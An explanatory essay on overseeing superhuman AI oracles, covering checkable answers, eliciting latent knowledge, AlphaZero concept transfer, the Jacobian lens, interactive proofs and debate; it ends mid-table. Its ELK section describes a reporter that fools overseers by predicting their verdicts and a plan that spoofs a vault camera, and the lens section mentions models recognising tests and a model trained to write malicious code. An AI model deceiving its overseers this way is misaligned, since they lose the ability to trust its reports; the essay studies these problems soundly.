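Guessing is worth slightly more in the second row because the guess may be the substitute, which is worth 0.6. The third row assumes that the oracle is as accurate as before, although training a model to give checkable answers can reduce its accuracy, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax.

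The third row also assumes that the doctor learns nothing from the oracle's silence. Suppose instead that the reasons can be checked whenever the best treatment is one of the first seven, and never when it is the eighth. A doctor who knows this and gets no answer can conclude that the eighth treatment is best. The payoff is back to 1, but the doctor has accepted an unchecked answer, inferred from the oracle's silence. An overseer who wants only checked information must therefore also make sure that nobody can infer anything about the best treatment from a refusal.

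So far, every answer has been true. Suppose now that an unchecked answer is false with probability q, and that acting on a false answer has a payoff of −4. This is worse than a wrong guess because a doctor who is guessing watches the patient closely and stops a useless treatment early, whereas one who trusts the oracle carries on. Accepting an unchecked answer then has an expected payoff of

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4) = 1 − 5q.

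This is better than guessing (0.125) only when q is below 0.175, so the doctor can tolerate at most about one false answer in six.

The doctor could also check the reasons where possible and accept the other 60 per cent of answers on trust. If the checked answers are all true, the payoff is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 5q). When q is 0.05, the payoff is 0.85, compared with 0.475 from refusing every unchecked answer. When q is 0.3, it is 0.10, which is worse than not consulting the oracle at all.

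The threshold for accepting an unchecked answer also depends on how bad a false answer could be. If acting on a false answer causes a loss of L, the doctor should accept only when q is below 0.875/(1 + L). If L is 1,000 instead of 4, the doctor should accept only when fewer than one answer in a thousand is false. An oracle reliable enough for choosing a treatment could therefore be far too unreliable for choosing an irreversible national policy.

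Answers can be false without deceit. In a paper on oil leases in Howard and Matheson's collection, Capen, Clapp and Campbell explain why the company that wins an auction has usually overestimated what it bought. If six companies each make an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the true value, the highest will be 71 per cent too high on average. An oracle that ranked a thousand possible drugs by rough estimates and reported the top score would have the same problem, and a longer list would make it worse. The oracle could correct for this before answering, but a doctor given only the name of the winning drug could not tell whether it had.

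### Guaranteed and enforced truthfulness

Reasons are also information, so the same subtraction gives their value. Suppose that q is below 0.175 and that the doctor can tell for certain whether an answer is true by checking the reasons. The doctor acts on the answer if it is true and guesses among the other seven treatments if it is false. The expected payoff is (1 − q) + q/7, compared with 1 − 5q for a doctor who accepts the answer unchecked. Reasons are therefore worth about 4.14 × q, which is 0.41 when one answer in ten is false, 0.08 when one in fifty is, and nothing when none are.

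If the oracle's truthfulness is guaranteed, q is zero, and reasons people can follow add nothing to this choice. An overseer who still refused answers without checkable reasons would cut the payoff from 1 to 0.475 and gain no protection, because there would be no false answers. This is the best argument for dropping the requirement, but it depends entirely on where the guarantee comes from.

Evans and colleagues point out that enforcing a standard of truthfulness requires either detecting violations or having a credible signal that a system complies. They propose two kinds of institution: adjudicators, who would rule on individual challenged statements, and certifiers, who would assess whether a whole system is robustly truthful. An adjudicator faced with a superhuman answer has the same problem as the doctor. Evans and colleagues also accept that any mechanism for deciding what is true will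 make errors.

Training has the same limit if it relies on people's judgements. Suppose developers reward an oracle for answers that human evaluators judge to be true. The evaluators catch false answers when they can check the reasons, and training then pushes q towards zero. When they can't check the reasons, they reward whatever looks true to them. What the oracle learned from the checkable questions may carry over and keep it truthful on the rest. But it may have learned to be accurate only when somebody could catch a mistake, and its answers to the checkable questions would look the same in both cases.

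If people enforce truthfulness only by checking answers, they can therefore guarantee it only on the questions they can check. They lose little by requiring checkable reasons on those questions, because the reasons are available. On the other 60 per cent, they lose a great deal by requiring them, and they have no guarantee that the oracle is truthful. Neither opponents nor supporters of the requirement can simply assume the answer that favours their side about whether the oracle is truthful on those questions.

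The argument would change if there were evidence of truthfulness that did not depend on people judging each answer. Evans and colleagues suggest having other AIs help the human evaluators, or building systems transparent enough for something like a lie detector to work on them. Either could give certifiers grounds for trusting a system on questions that no adjudicator could settle. For the treatments, the evidence would only have to show that q is below 0.175, which is a much weaker claim than that the oracle never states a falsehood.

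### What the example leaves out

The doctor's problem has a fixed list of options and known payoffs, which makes bare answers look more useful than they often are. A real patient may prefer a treatment with a lower chance of success if it preserves her voice. An oracle that ranks treatments by survival alone will name the wrong one for her, and the answer "number five" doesn't show that the ranking depended on a judgement about what matters. She could tell the oracle her preferences in advance, but people often discover what they care about only when they see what they would have to give up.

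Three bits are no longer always enough if the doctor knows something that the oracle doesn't, because that knowledge can make the discarded detail useful again. If the patient is allergic to the treatment that the oracle names, the doctor is back to guessing among the other seven. A full ranking of the eight treatments would solve this, but it would take 16 bits because there are 40,320 possible rankings. Blackwell proved that if one source can be coarsened into another, the first remains at least as good after the decision-maker adds an independent observation to each.

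An oracle's reasons can also show that the question was badly put. Suppose the doctor asks which treatment will get the patient out of hospital soonest. A truthful oracle might name one that gets the patient home in two days but is followed by a relapse a month later. Because the answer is true, even a perfect check of its truth would find nothing wrong. A doctor who read the reasons would notice that they were all about the length of the stay, and would ask a different question.

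Finally, people can reuse reasons. A doctor who learns that a treatment works only in patients who lack a certain enzyme can test the next patient's blood without consulting the oracle. This matters less while the doctor can easily ask the oracle again, and more if access to it ends or if somebody wants to use the knowledge to develop a ninth treatment. The example leaves out this last benefit because its list of treatments is fixed.

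Reasons that people can follow can be valuable for all these purposes even when q is zero. This is a good argument for asking an oracle to give reasons whenever it can, but a much weaker one for refusing answers that come without them. A doctor who refuses such an answer loses the treatment and still doesn't get the reasons.

### Delegating the decision or asking for advice

People who rely on human experts face a similar choice between following advice and judging it for themselves. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares two options for a principal, who has authority over a decision, when an agent knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can let the agent decide, or listen to the agent and then decide.

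The dose problem shows the trade-off simply. Suppose that an expert knows the best dose but always wants the patient to have 0.1 more. If the doctor believed the expert's exact figures, the expert would add 0.1 to each of them. The doctor would learn to subtract it, and the expert would then add more. The expert can therefore credibly say only whether the best dose is above or below 0.3. The doctor gives 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below, and the expected harm is about 0.031. If the doctor instead lets the expert set the dose, the harm is only 0.01, even though the dose is always 0.1 too high.

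With a bias of 0.3, the expert can say nothing that the doctor should believe. The doctor gives 0.5, and the expected harm is 0.083. If the expert decided instead, the harm would be 0.09, so it is now slightly better for the doctor to keep control.

Dessein found that principals do better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with their own uncertainty, and that keeping a veto usually makes them worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This raises a doubt about tool AI, which gives a person the final say over every plan. An agent who knows that the principal might refuse has a reason to propose whatever will be accepted, and the principal then learns less from each proposal.

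These results apply only loosely to oracles. The doctor in the dose problem knows exactly how biased the expert is, and that bias can do only limited harm. Overseers of an oracle may know neither its aims nor how much damage a bad answer could do. Foerster and Habermacher point out that Dessein's result also covers the case where objectives differ considerably, in which a decision-maker may keep authority and put up with poor communication to avoid losing control. Someone who fears that an oracle's aims are very different from people's can therefore accept Dessein's result and still refuse to defer to the oracle.

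The principal may also be able to limit the precision of the expert's information without learning what it contains, as in *Informational control and organizational design*. Dessein favors delegating to a perfectly informed expert when the two sides want similar things, but this control reverses that conclusion. Limiting an oracle's inputs might have a similar effect, although it would also give up some of the superhuman knowledge that people wanted from it.

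A truthful oracle also differs from Dessein's expert because it cannot exaggerate the dose. If it were forthcoming as well, the doctor could ask for the exact figure, believe it and keep control of the decision, with no loss from bias or vagueness. The doctor would then be tempted to delegate only if they could not understand the answer or had no time to deal with it.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2005) study this second obstacle in *Modes of Communication*. In their account, the expert works to make a message clear, the listener works to absorb it, and communication may fail if either does too little. The expert can try to convey the substance of the matter or can give the listener grounds for believing the expert. An oracle can do the first by giving reasons people can check, and the second through its track record.

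Mattsson and colleagues leave open how to trade opacity against truthfulness for users with limited resources. In the treatment example, at least, the two uses of a doctor's time can be valued. When one answer in fifty is false, going through the reasons for an answer is worth 0.08. If the same time would be worth more than that to other patients, the doctor should act on the answer without reading the reasons. But the doctor first has to know that the error rate is one in fifty. An hour spent finding that out helps with every later answer of the same kind, while an hour spent on one treatment's reasons mostly helps with that treatment.

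## Putting machine knowledge into human concepts

How much is lost by limiting an oracle to understandable answers depends heavily on u, the chance that nobody can describe the best option to the person who has to choose. For real questions, u depends on how closely the machine's concepts match people's and on whether people can learn the concepts they lack.

### Knowledge without words

A machine can learn to use a regularity that nobody has named. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a civilisation that has machine learning but has never discovered Newton's laws. Its astronomers train a neural network on a few hundred days of observations, and the network then accurately predicts where the planets will be many days later. The network has learned a large set of numbers that turns past positions into future ones, but no part of it is labelled "gravity". This is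 enough for astronomers who only want the positions, but to know how to steer a rocket, they need a concept that they don't have.

The mismatch can also run the other way, when people ask about something that has no counterpart in the machine. The discussion *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* sets this out formally. A person and an AI receive the same observations, but the person describes the world with one set of possible states, S, and the AI with another, S′. The natural way for the AI to answer a question is to use a map

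c: S′ → S,

which turns each of the AI's states into the matching human one, and then to answer the question about that. The trouble is that c may not exist for every state. People might think in terms of rigid objects, while the AI represents small parts that can move from one object to another. "How many objects are in the bag?" has an obvious answer for three marbles, but not for three lumps of dough that are slowly merging.

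### Information that training cannot reach

People may share a vocabulary with a machine and still be unable to get an answer out of it. In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers know how to train models only on information they can access, although they want models to use other information too. According to the summary in the Alignment Newsletter, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model that learned from other checkable information would supply it correctly. For example, a system trained to forecast one day ahead might forecast a month ahead just as well. Information that meets neither condition is inaccessible.

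Christiano gives the example of asking a model what a person called Alice is thinking. Developers can train the model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing each prediction with what she says. The model may predict her words by representing her thoughts in detail. But nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?", so developers can't reward it for getting that answer right.

Alice's thoughts may have no single correct description, in which case people lose nothing by failing to extract one. The worrying cases are questions with a plain answer that the machine's predictions depend on but people cannot check.

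### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a specific research problem for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of locks, sensors and other machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search program tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

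People can't follow most of the sequences, so they judge them by the footage. A sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and then feeds the camera a false picture would look as good as one that stops the thief. The predictor must represent the trick in some form, or it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. People have the words to describe what happened, but they lack a way to make the system report it.

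They could add a second output, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered correctly on the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
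- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, and people can tell | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has taken it, and people can tell | No | No |
| A thief has taken it, and the footage fools people | No | Yes |

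Training covers only the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers, so it can't tell them apart by their answers. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenes, the direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches them all. Training that rewards agreement with the labels would then favour the simulator.

An oracle could therefore earn a perfect record on checkable questions just by predicting people's verdicts.

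### Attempts to separate the two reporters

The obvious remedy is to find training examples on which the two reporters disagree. Christiano and colleagues look for them through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail.

The builder first proposes having one person operate the vault, try to fool a human observer, and supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. If the operator exploits one that the observer overlooks, a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and checks all hundred. That reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, but it would fail later, when the AI used some fact about transistors that no person knew.

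People could try to close the gap by learning more, so the builder gives them AI assistants to help with science. These are trained by methods such as debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if these assistants work as intended, adjusting a network's numbers to fit data might reach some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than science does. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might cost much more to train, which would give developers a reason to do without it.

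The builder's most ambitious proposal is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would make their predictions most accurate. Concept mismatch is a problem here too, because the most accurate picture might not include concepts like diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted it could then predict the footage perfectly without being able to say whether the diamond was still there.

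Even then, Christiano and colleagues don't think people would necessarily be stuck. They imagine aliens handing us the program that runs our universe, together with a video of ourselves walking around in it. Working out the program's rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar things might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. Christiano and colleagues would still want a procedure for recognising the right match.

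Another approach is to leave the data alone and favour some kinds of reporter over others, such as the simplest. But a participant in the discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* points out that a strong demand for simplicity could rule out the direct translator, which may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar weakness in proposals to detect a human simulator by adapting it to other tasks, such as predicting how uncertain people are. Someone could scramble a simulator so that nobody could adapt it. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, the scrambled simulator could still be simpler and faster than the translator.

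None of this shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The breaker may use any logically and physically possible situation, however unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when AI systems are far more capable than people. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also be honest on hard ones, since translating may be the most natural way to use what the predictor has already computed.

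That hope depends on the predictor having something like the concept of a diamond. The forum post *core assumptions of elk* says that the whole problem rests on this assumption. The rest of the predictor can be alien, but its concepts must overlap with human ones here. Otherwise, there may be no natural difference between the two reporters.

Chess offers some evidence that such overlap can arise without anyone arranging it. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. But people and AlphaZero play the same game, whereas a system that predicts economies or ecosystems has more ways to divide its subject into concepts.

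### Asking only whether people are safe

Christiano and colleagues address only what they call the narrow version of the problem, which covers plain questions about the world with unambiguous answers, and argue that this may be enough. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano likewise claims that extracting knowledge only in straightforward cases would do much to make powerful AI safe to deploy.

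This is a surprising claim, because the plans people would want from such a system are anything but straightforward. Suppose that an oracle proposes a plan of two thousand steps to end a pandemic, and that nobody can follow it. The argument for narrow elicitation is that the overseers don't need to follow it:

1. They can ask plain questions about the outcome. Will the people who are alive today still be alive in five years? Will their instruments show them what is really happening? Will anyone have drugged, imprisoned or deceived them?
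2. If a trustworthy reporter gives a bad answer to any of these, they reject the plan. They don't have to find out which of the two thousand steps causes the harm.
3. If every answer is good, they still don't know whether the plan is a good one. But the people living with its results will be safe, informed and free to think, so they can judge it later with more time and more evidence.
4. The overseers can therefore choose the plan that keeps people in this position and that those people would go on to approve.

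Christiano and colleagues think that answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. If so, people could use a great deal of superhuman knowledge without understanding it. For example, after learning that the patient will be alive in a year and able to speak and change treatment, the doctor could give her the numbered bottle that nobody can describe.

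Narrow questions also avoid much of the summary problem, which is the difficulty of defining a good description of a plan. A direct translator does not choose its words for their effect on the reader. Asking whether anyone would survive is enough to rule out a plan that ends all disease by killing everyone.

People can also ask about an outcome without guessing what might cause it. Someone worried about the bacon microbe could ask about soil bacteria only if they thought of them first. Asking whether people in the region will have enough to eat covers soil bacteria and anything else that could ruin a harvest.

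Narrow questions do far less to help people choose between two harmless plans. One tax reform might raise incomes by 10 per cent and another by 1 per cent, while both leave everyone alive and well informed. Under this argument, people would compare the plans later, which works well only if the country can still change course. The safety questions must therefore cover whether people could undo a plan as well as whether they would be free to criticise it.

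Even a perfect translator can report only what the predictor represents. *Is ELK enough?* explores cases in which the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains everything needed to work it out, but some reasonable predictor designs would still lead to the answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. This could happen if a plan permanently cuts the camera off from the room, because tracking the real diamond would no longer help a predictor whose only task is to predict the footage.

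The argument is weakest where the meaning of "safe" becomes unclear. Suppose the oracle's plan gives everyone an implant that improves memory and slightly changes what they enjoy. The reporter could describe every physical effect truthfully, and people would still disagree about whether the recipients were safe, or whether their later approval should count. Persuasion raises the same difficulty. People who have spent ten years reading a machine's arguments, all of them sound, may approve of things they would reject today. They might have learned something, or the machine might have steered them by choosing which arguments to show.

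Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside. An overseer could do the same by rejecting every plan for which the answer to "will people be safe?" is unclear. That is prudent, but it has a similar drawback to limiting the oracle to understandable answers. The more a plan changes human life, the more likely it is to raise questions that today's idea of safety doesn't settle, so this rule would exclude some of the most ambitious plans.

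Better training on narrow questions may not help here. The same participant in *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where a system trained only on answers to objective questions would get any information about human values. For example, labels for where diamonds are do not determine whether an altered person's consent is valid.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

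People might be able to learn a machine's concept even if it has no human name. The main evidence is the chess study in which four grandmasters solved more puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the final version of that work.

The researchers first looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. They took two versions of the program that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess strength. Under the Elo formula, a player with that advantage should score about 61 per cent. They kept only positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves.

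AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and its network turns every position along the way into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the program preferred with others that it judged worse. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one. They looked for a list of weights, v, such that

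v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t,

and chose the v with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. Such a v is what they call a concept. It measures some quality that the better plan has at least as much of as the worse one at every step. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating each concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested whether it found the right moves in others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

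Schut and colleagues then applied a second filter, for novelty, which kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first. About 17 of every thousand candidates would pass both.

They also had a rough indication that there was something new to find. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions produced numbers that varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for the human positions. They treat the number of directions only as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts.

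Four grandmasters then took part. The acknowledgements in the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, list them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

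| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

The experiment's weakness is its lack of a comparison group. When Schut and colleagues taught concepts to the weaker versions of AlphaZero, they also trained such versions on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. They describe no such comparison for the grandmasters, who might have improved partly because a dozen surprising solutions had taught them to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas.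 They assigned puzzles at random to the first and last rounds, which guards against a deliberately easier final test. But with four puzzles per concept in each round, one round could still be easier by chance.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small for the variation in their results, which were eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles. Treating the 13 concepts as independent gives a standard error of at least about 0.3, which puts the average gain nearly three standard errors above zero at best. This is still evidence against chance, but it is weaker than the published figure suggests. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

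One of the successful lessons shows what the players were learning. In a puzzle from the first round, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn to attack it, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the opposing king. Several moves later, this allows White to give up the queen, the strongest piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

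No one has defined that concept exactly. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but they warn that this description may not capture it and admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. The player apparently learned to use the concept even though neither the player nor the researchers could define it. Examples can therefore sometimes convey concepts that people can't put into words, which makes u smaller than it would be if every answer had to include a definition.

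Other lessons failed. One taught the idea of giving up material in return for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but rejected it in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. The preprint also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. They may have understood the idea but not trusted it over their own habits.

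The study doesn't show what share of a machine's superhuman knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts of one simple mathematical form, then discarded nearly all of the candidates before any person saw them. They also set aside whatever part of AlphaZero's strength comes from raw calculation, which can't be taught. Their students were among the best chess players alive, and people have studied chess for centuries. A finance minister may be much further from understanding a superhuman oracle's economic concepts than Kramnik was from understanding AlphaZero's chess concepts.

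Chess also made it easy to check what people had learned. AlphaZero's moves could serve as the correct answers because its games had already proved its strength. An oracle's concept for managing an economy would have no such record. People might learn to apply the concept fluently and agree with the oracle every time without finding out whether the concept was any good.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

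Researchers can also look inside a model for concepts it is using but has not mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed one method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a model's internal activity makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, which later layers update, and the last layer turns the result into a score for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in h at a given layer would alter the numbers in the last layer. They averaged this effect over positions in the text and a thousand prompts, which gave one matrix, J, for each layer. Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's usual scoring step gives the list of words. The averaging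 separates words that h makes the model more likely to produce in general from words the model is about to produce in one particular text.

The lists often contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, its lists included "halfway" and "done". When it read a protein's raw sequence, the lists indicated the protein's function. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" showed that a model had recognised that it was being tested. For a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

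This is promising for the vault. The lens needs no labels about the diamond, so it gives a model no human verdicts to imitate. If a predictor built on a language model based its prediction on a theft, the word "stolen" might appear in the lens's lists even while the reporter's answer was that all was well. Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that a model reasons with the same representations it uses to report. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even without interruptions. When they removed the corresponding representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

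Lists of words are much less informative than answers, though. "Fake" could refer to the diamond, the footage or the whole exercise. A model that had predicted what the guards would believe might also have "safe" on its list, and the overseer would have to decide which word described the vault and which described the guards' beliefs. The basic lens also handles only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an openly available model. This helps check the method but does not test it on hidden knowledge.

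The lens cannot read most of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues call the part it can read the J-space. In a summary of the work, Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, the model still conversed fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more advanced abilities. This is somewhat reassuring because, if difficult reasoning has to pass through concepts that the model can put into words, a complicated plan to deceive people should leave readable traces, and what the lens cannot read may be mostly grammar and routine recall.

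But superhuman knowledge could also be in that remainder. People recognise a face without being able to say how, and a model might judge a protein or a market in the same way. The lens would then show the conclusion, as it did with the protein's function, but not the steps from the sequence to the word. An overseer could understand the conclusion but would not see the reasons for it.

The lens also depends on the model having a vocabulary of words. AlphaZero outputs moves and evaluations, so the same calculation would only return more of those. For the network that predicts the planets, it would return positions in the sky. People would have to learn the ideas behind those outputs from examples, as the grandmasters did, or rely on testing the outputs instead.

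## What it takes to check an answer one could not have found

An overseer who cannot understand the ideas behind an answer may still be able to check whether it is right. For example, anyone can check an oracle's factorization of a number by multiplying the factors, without knowing how the oracle found them. Computer scientists have studied the limits of this kind of checking for more than fifty years, and their results are the clearest guide to which superhuman answers an oracle could still give under a rule that allows only checkable ones.

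### Completeness and soundness

A check is a procedure that takes a question, a proposed answer and any supporting material from the oracle, and either accepts or rejects the answer. A good check has two properties:

- Completeness: if the answer is true, some supporting material will lead the check to accept it.
- Soundness: if the answer is false, no supporting material will lead the check to accept it.

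Many checks involve chance and have these properties only approximately. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the check to accept a true answer with a probability c above one half, and a false one with a probability of at most s, which is below one half. Repeating the check and taking the majority result widens the gap between these probabilities. If a check is right two times in three and its errors are independent, the majority result of 101 runs will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

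The check must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false answer, whatever the oracle sends. The overseer then does not need to trust the oracle. But a check that rejects everything is also sound. The objection to restricted oracles is about completeness, because an incomplete check rejects some true answers.

### Short certificates

Suppose a hospital needs a night roster and has three doctors, Ahmed, Brown and Clark. Ahmed or Brown must work, Ahmed and Clark cannot work together, and Brown will work only if Clark does. "Ahmed alone" meets all three conditions, as anyone can confirm by checking each one. With three doctors there are only eight rosters to try. With 300 doctors there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but checking a proposed roster still takes one pass through the conditions.

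The proposed roster is a certificate, meaning evidence that settles the question once somebody has it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists believe that finding certificates is sometimes much harder than checking them, though nobody has proved it.

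Certificates of this kind can only confirm a "yes" answer. If the oracle reports that no roster of the 300 doctors meets the conditions, it generally has no short proof to offer. This matters because people often want the best option, and confirming that a roster costs the least means ruling out every cheaper one. The overseer can check that the oracle's roster works and fits the budget, but not that no cheaper roster exists. A hospital that only needs to stay within its budget doesn't need that second check. People disagree about how many real-world plans come with such a certificate.

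### Questioning a stronger prover

An overseer who asks questions the oracle cannot predict can check some claims that have no short certificate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true.

A simple case is a colour-blind overseer with two socks that look the same to them. The oracle claims that the socks differ. One round of the check goes like this:

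1. The overseer holds the socks behind their back and secretly tosses a coin. On heads they swap the socks, and on tails they don't.
2. They show the socks again and ask the oracle whether they swapped them.
3. If the socks differ, the oracle can always answer correctly. If the socks are identical, it can only guess, and will be wrong half the time.

After 20 rounds, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of surviving. The overseer is then almost certain that the socks differ, but still can't see the difference. People could use a similar test to establish that a machine is drawing a real distinction they have no word for. They would not learn what the distinction is, just as the overseer can't tell whether the oracle is going by colour or by a loose thread.

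Interactive proofs can also verify calculations that are far too long for the verifier to repeat. Suppose the oracle claims to know how many rosters satisfy a rule. To keep the arithmetic short, take two doctors and the rule that at least one of them must work. Let a be 1 if the first doctor works and 0 if not, and let b do the same for the second. The rule then becomes the formula

f(a, b) = a + b − ab,

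which is 1 for an allowed roster and 0 for a forbidden one. Three of the four rosters are allowed, but the oracle claims that all four are.

The verifier asks the oracle to add up f over both values of b and send the result as a formula in a. The true result is a + 1, whose values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 3. To support a false total of 4, the oracle has to send a different formula, such as 2a + 1. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5, and asks the oracle to prove its formula's value there. That value is 11, but the true one is 6. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so almost any random number leaves the oracle with another false claim to prove. The next round does the same for b. The verifier then works out f at the two random numbers and almost certainly finds that the oracle's figure is wrong. With 300 doctors, this method, called sum-check, takes 300 rounds instead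 of a check of all 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

A theorem extends the idea to all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real oracle has. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) surveys more practical versions in which the prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier's time is almost proportional to the length of the question.

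Sum-check includes a step that human judgement cannot perform. The verifier has to evaluate the rule at a = 5, which doesn't describe any possible roster. A formula has a value there, but a person who can tell whether a contract is fair can't say how fair it would be if the first clause were present five times. The theory treats human judgement as a black box, which people can consult but not look inside. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box, so those theorems don't cover any question whose answer depends on what people would judge to be fair, safe or well argued.

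### Debate

A second prover gets round this difficulty. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge:

1. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to some limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
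4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to expose the other's mistakes.

Debate can handle claims about which option is best. "AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday. If somewhere better exists, her opponent Bob can win by naming it, so he says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of argument until it reaches a statement the judge can settle, so nobody has to list everything that matters about Alaska and Bali.

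To study how far this reaches, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time program, H. If Alice gives one statement x and the judge checks it, debate can settle the questions in NP. If Bob may reply with y, Alice is right when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question. Each further exchange adds another layer. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE. Interactive proofs with one prover reach the same class, but debate still works when the judge is a black box.

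Counting primes shows how the dispute narrows. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She has to divide the range in two and state a count for each half, with the two adding up to 26. At least one count must be false, and Bob picks a half whose count is false. Alice then divides that half, and they continue until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
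|---|---|---|
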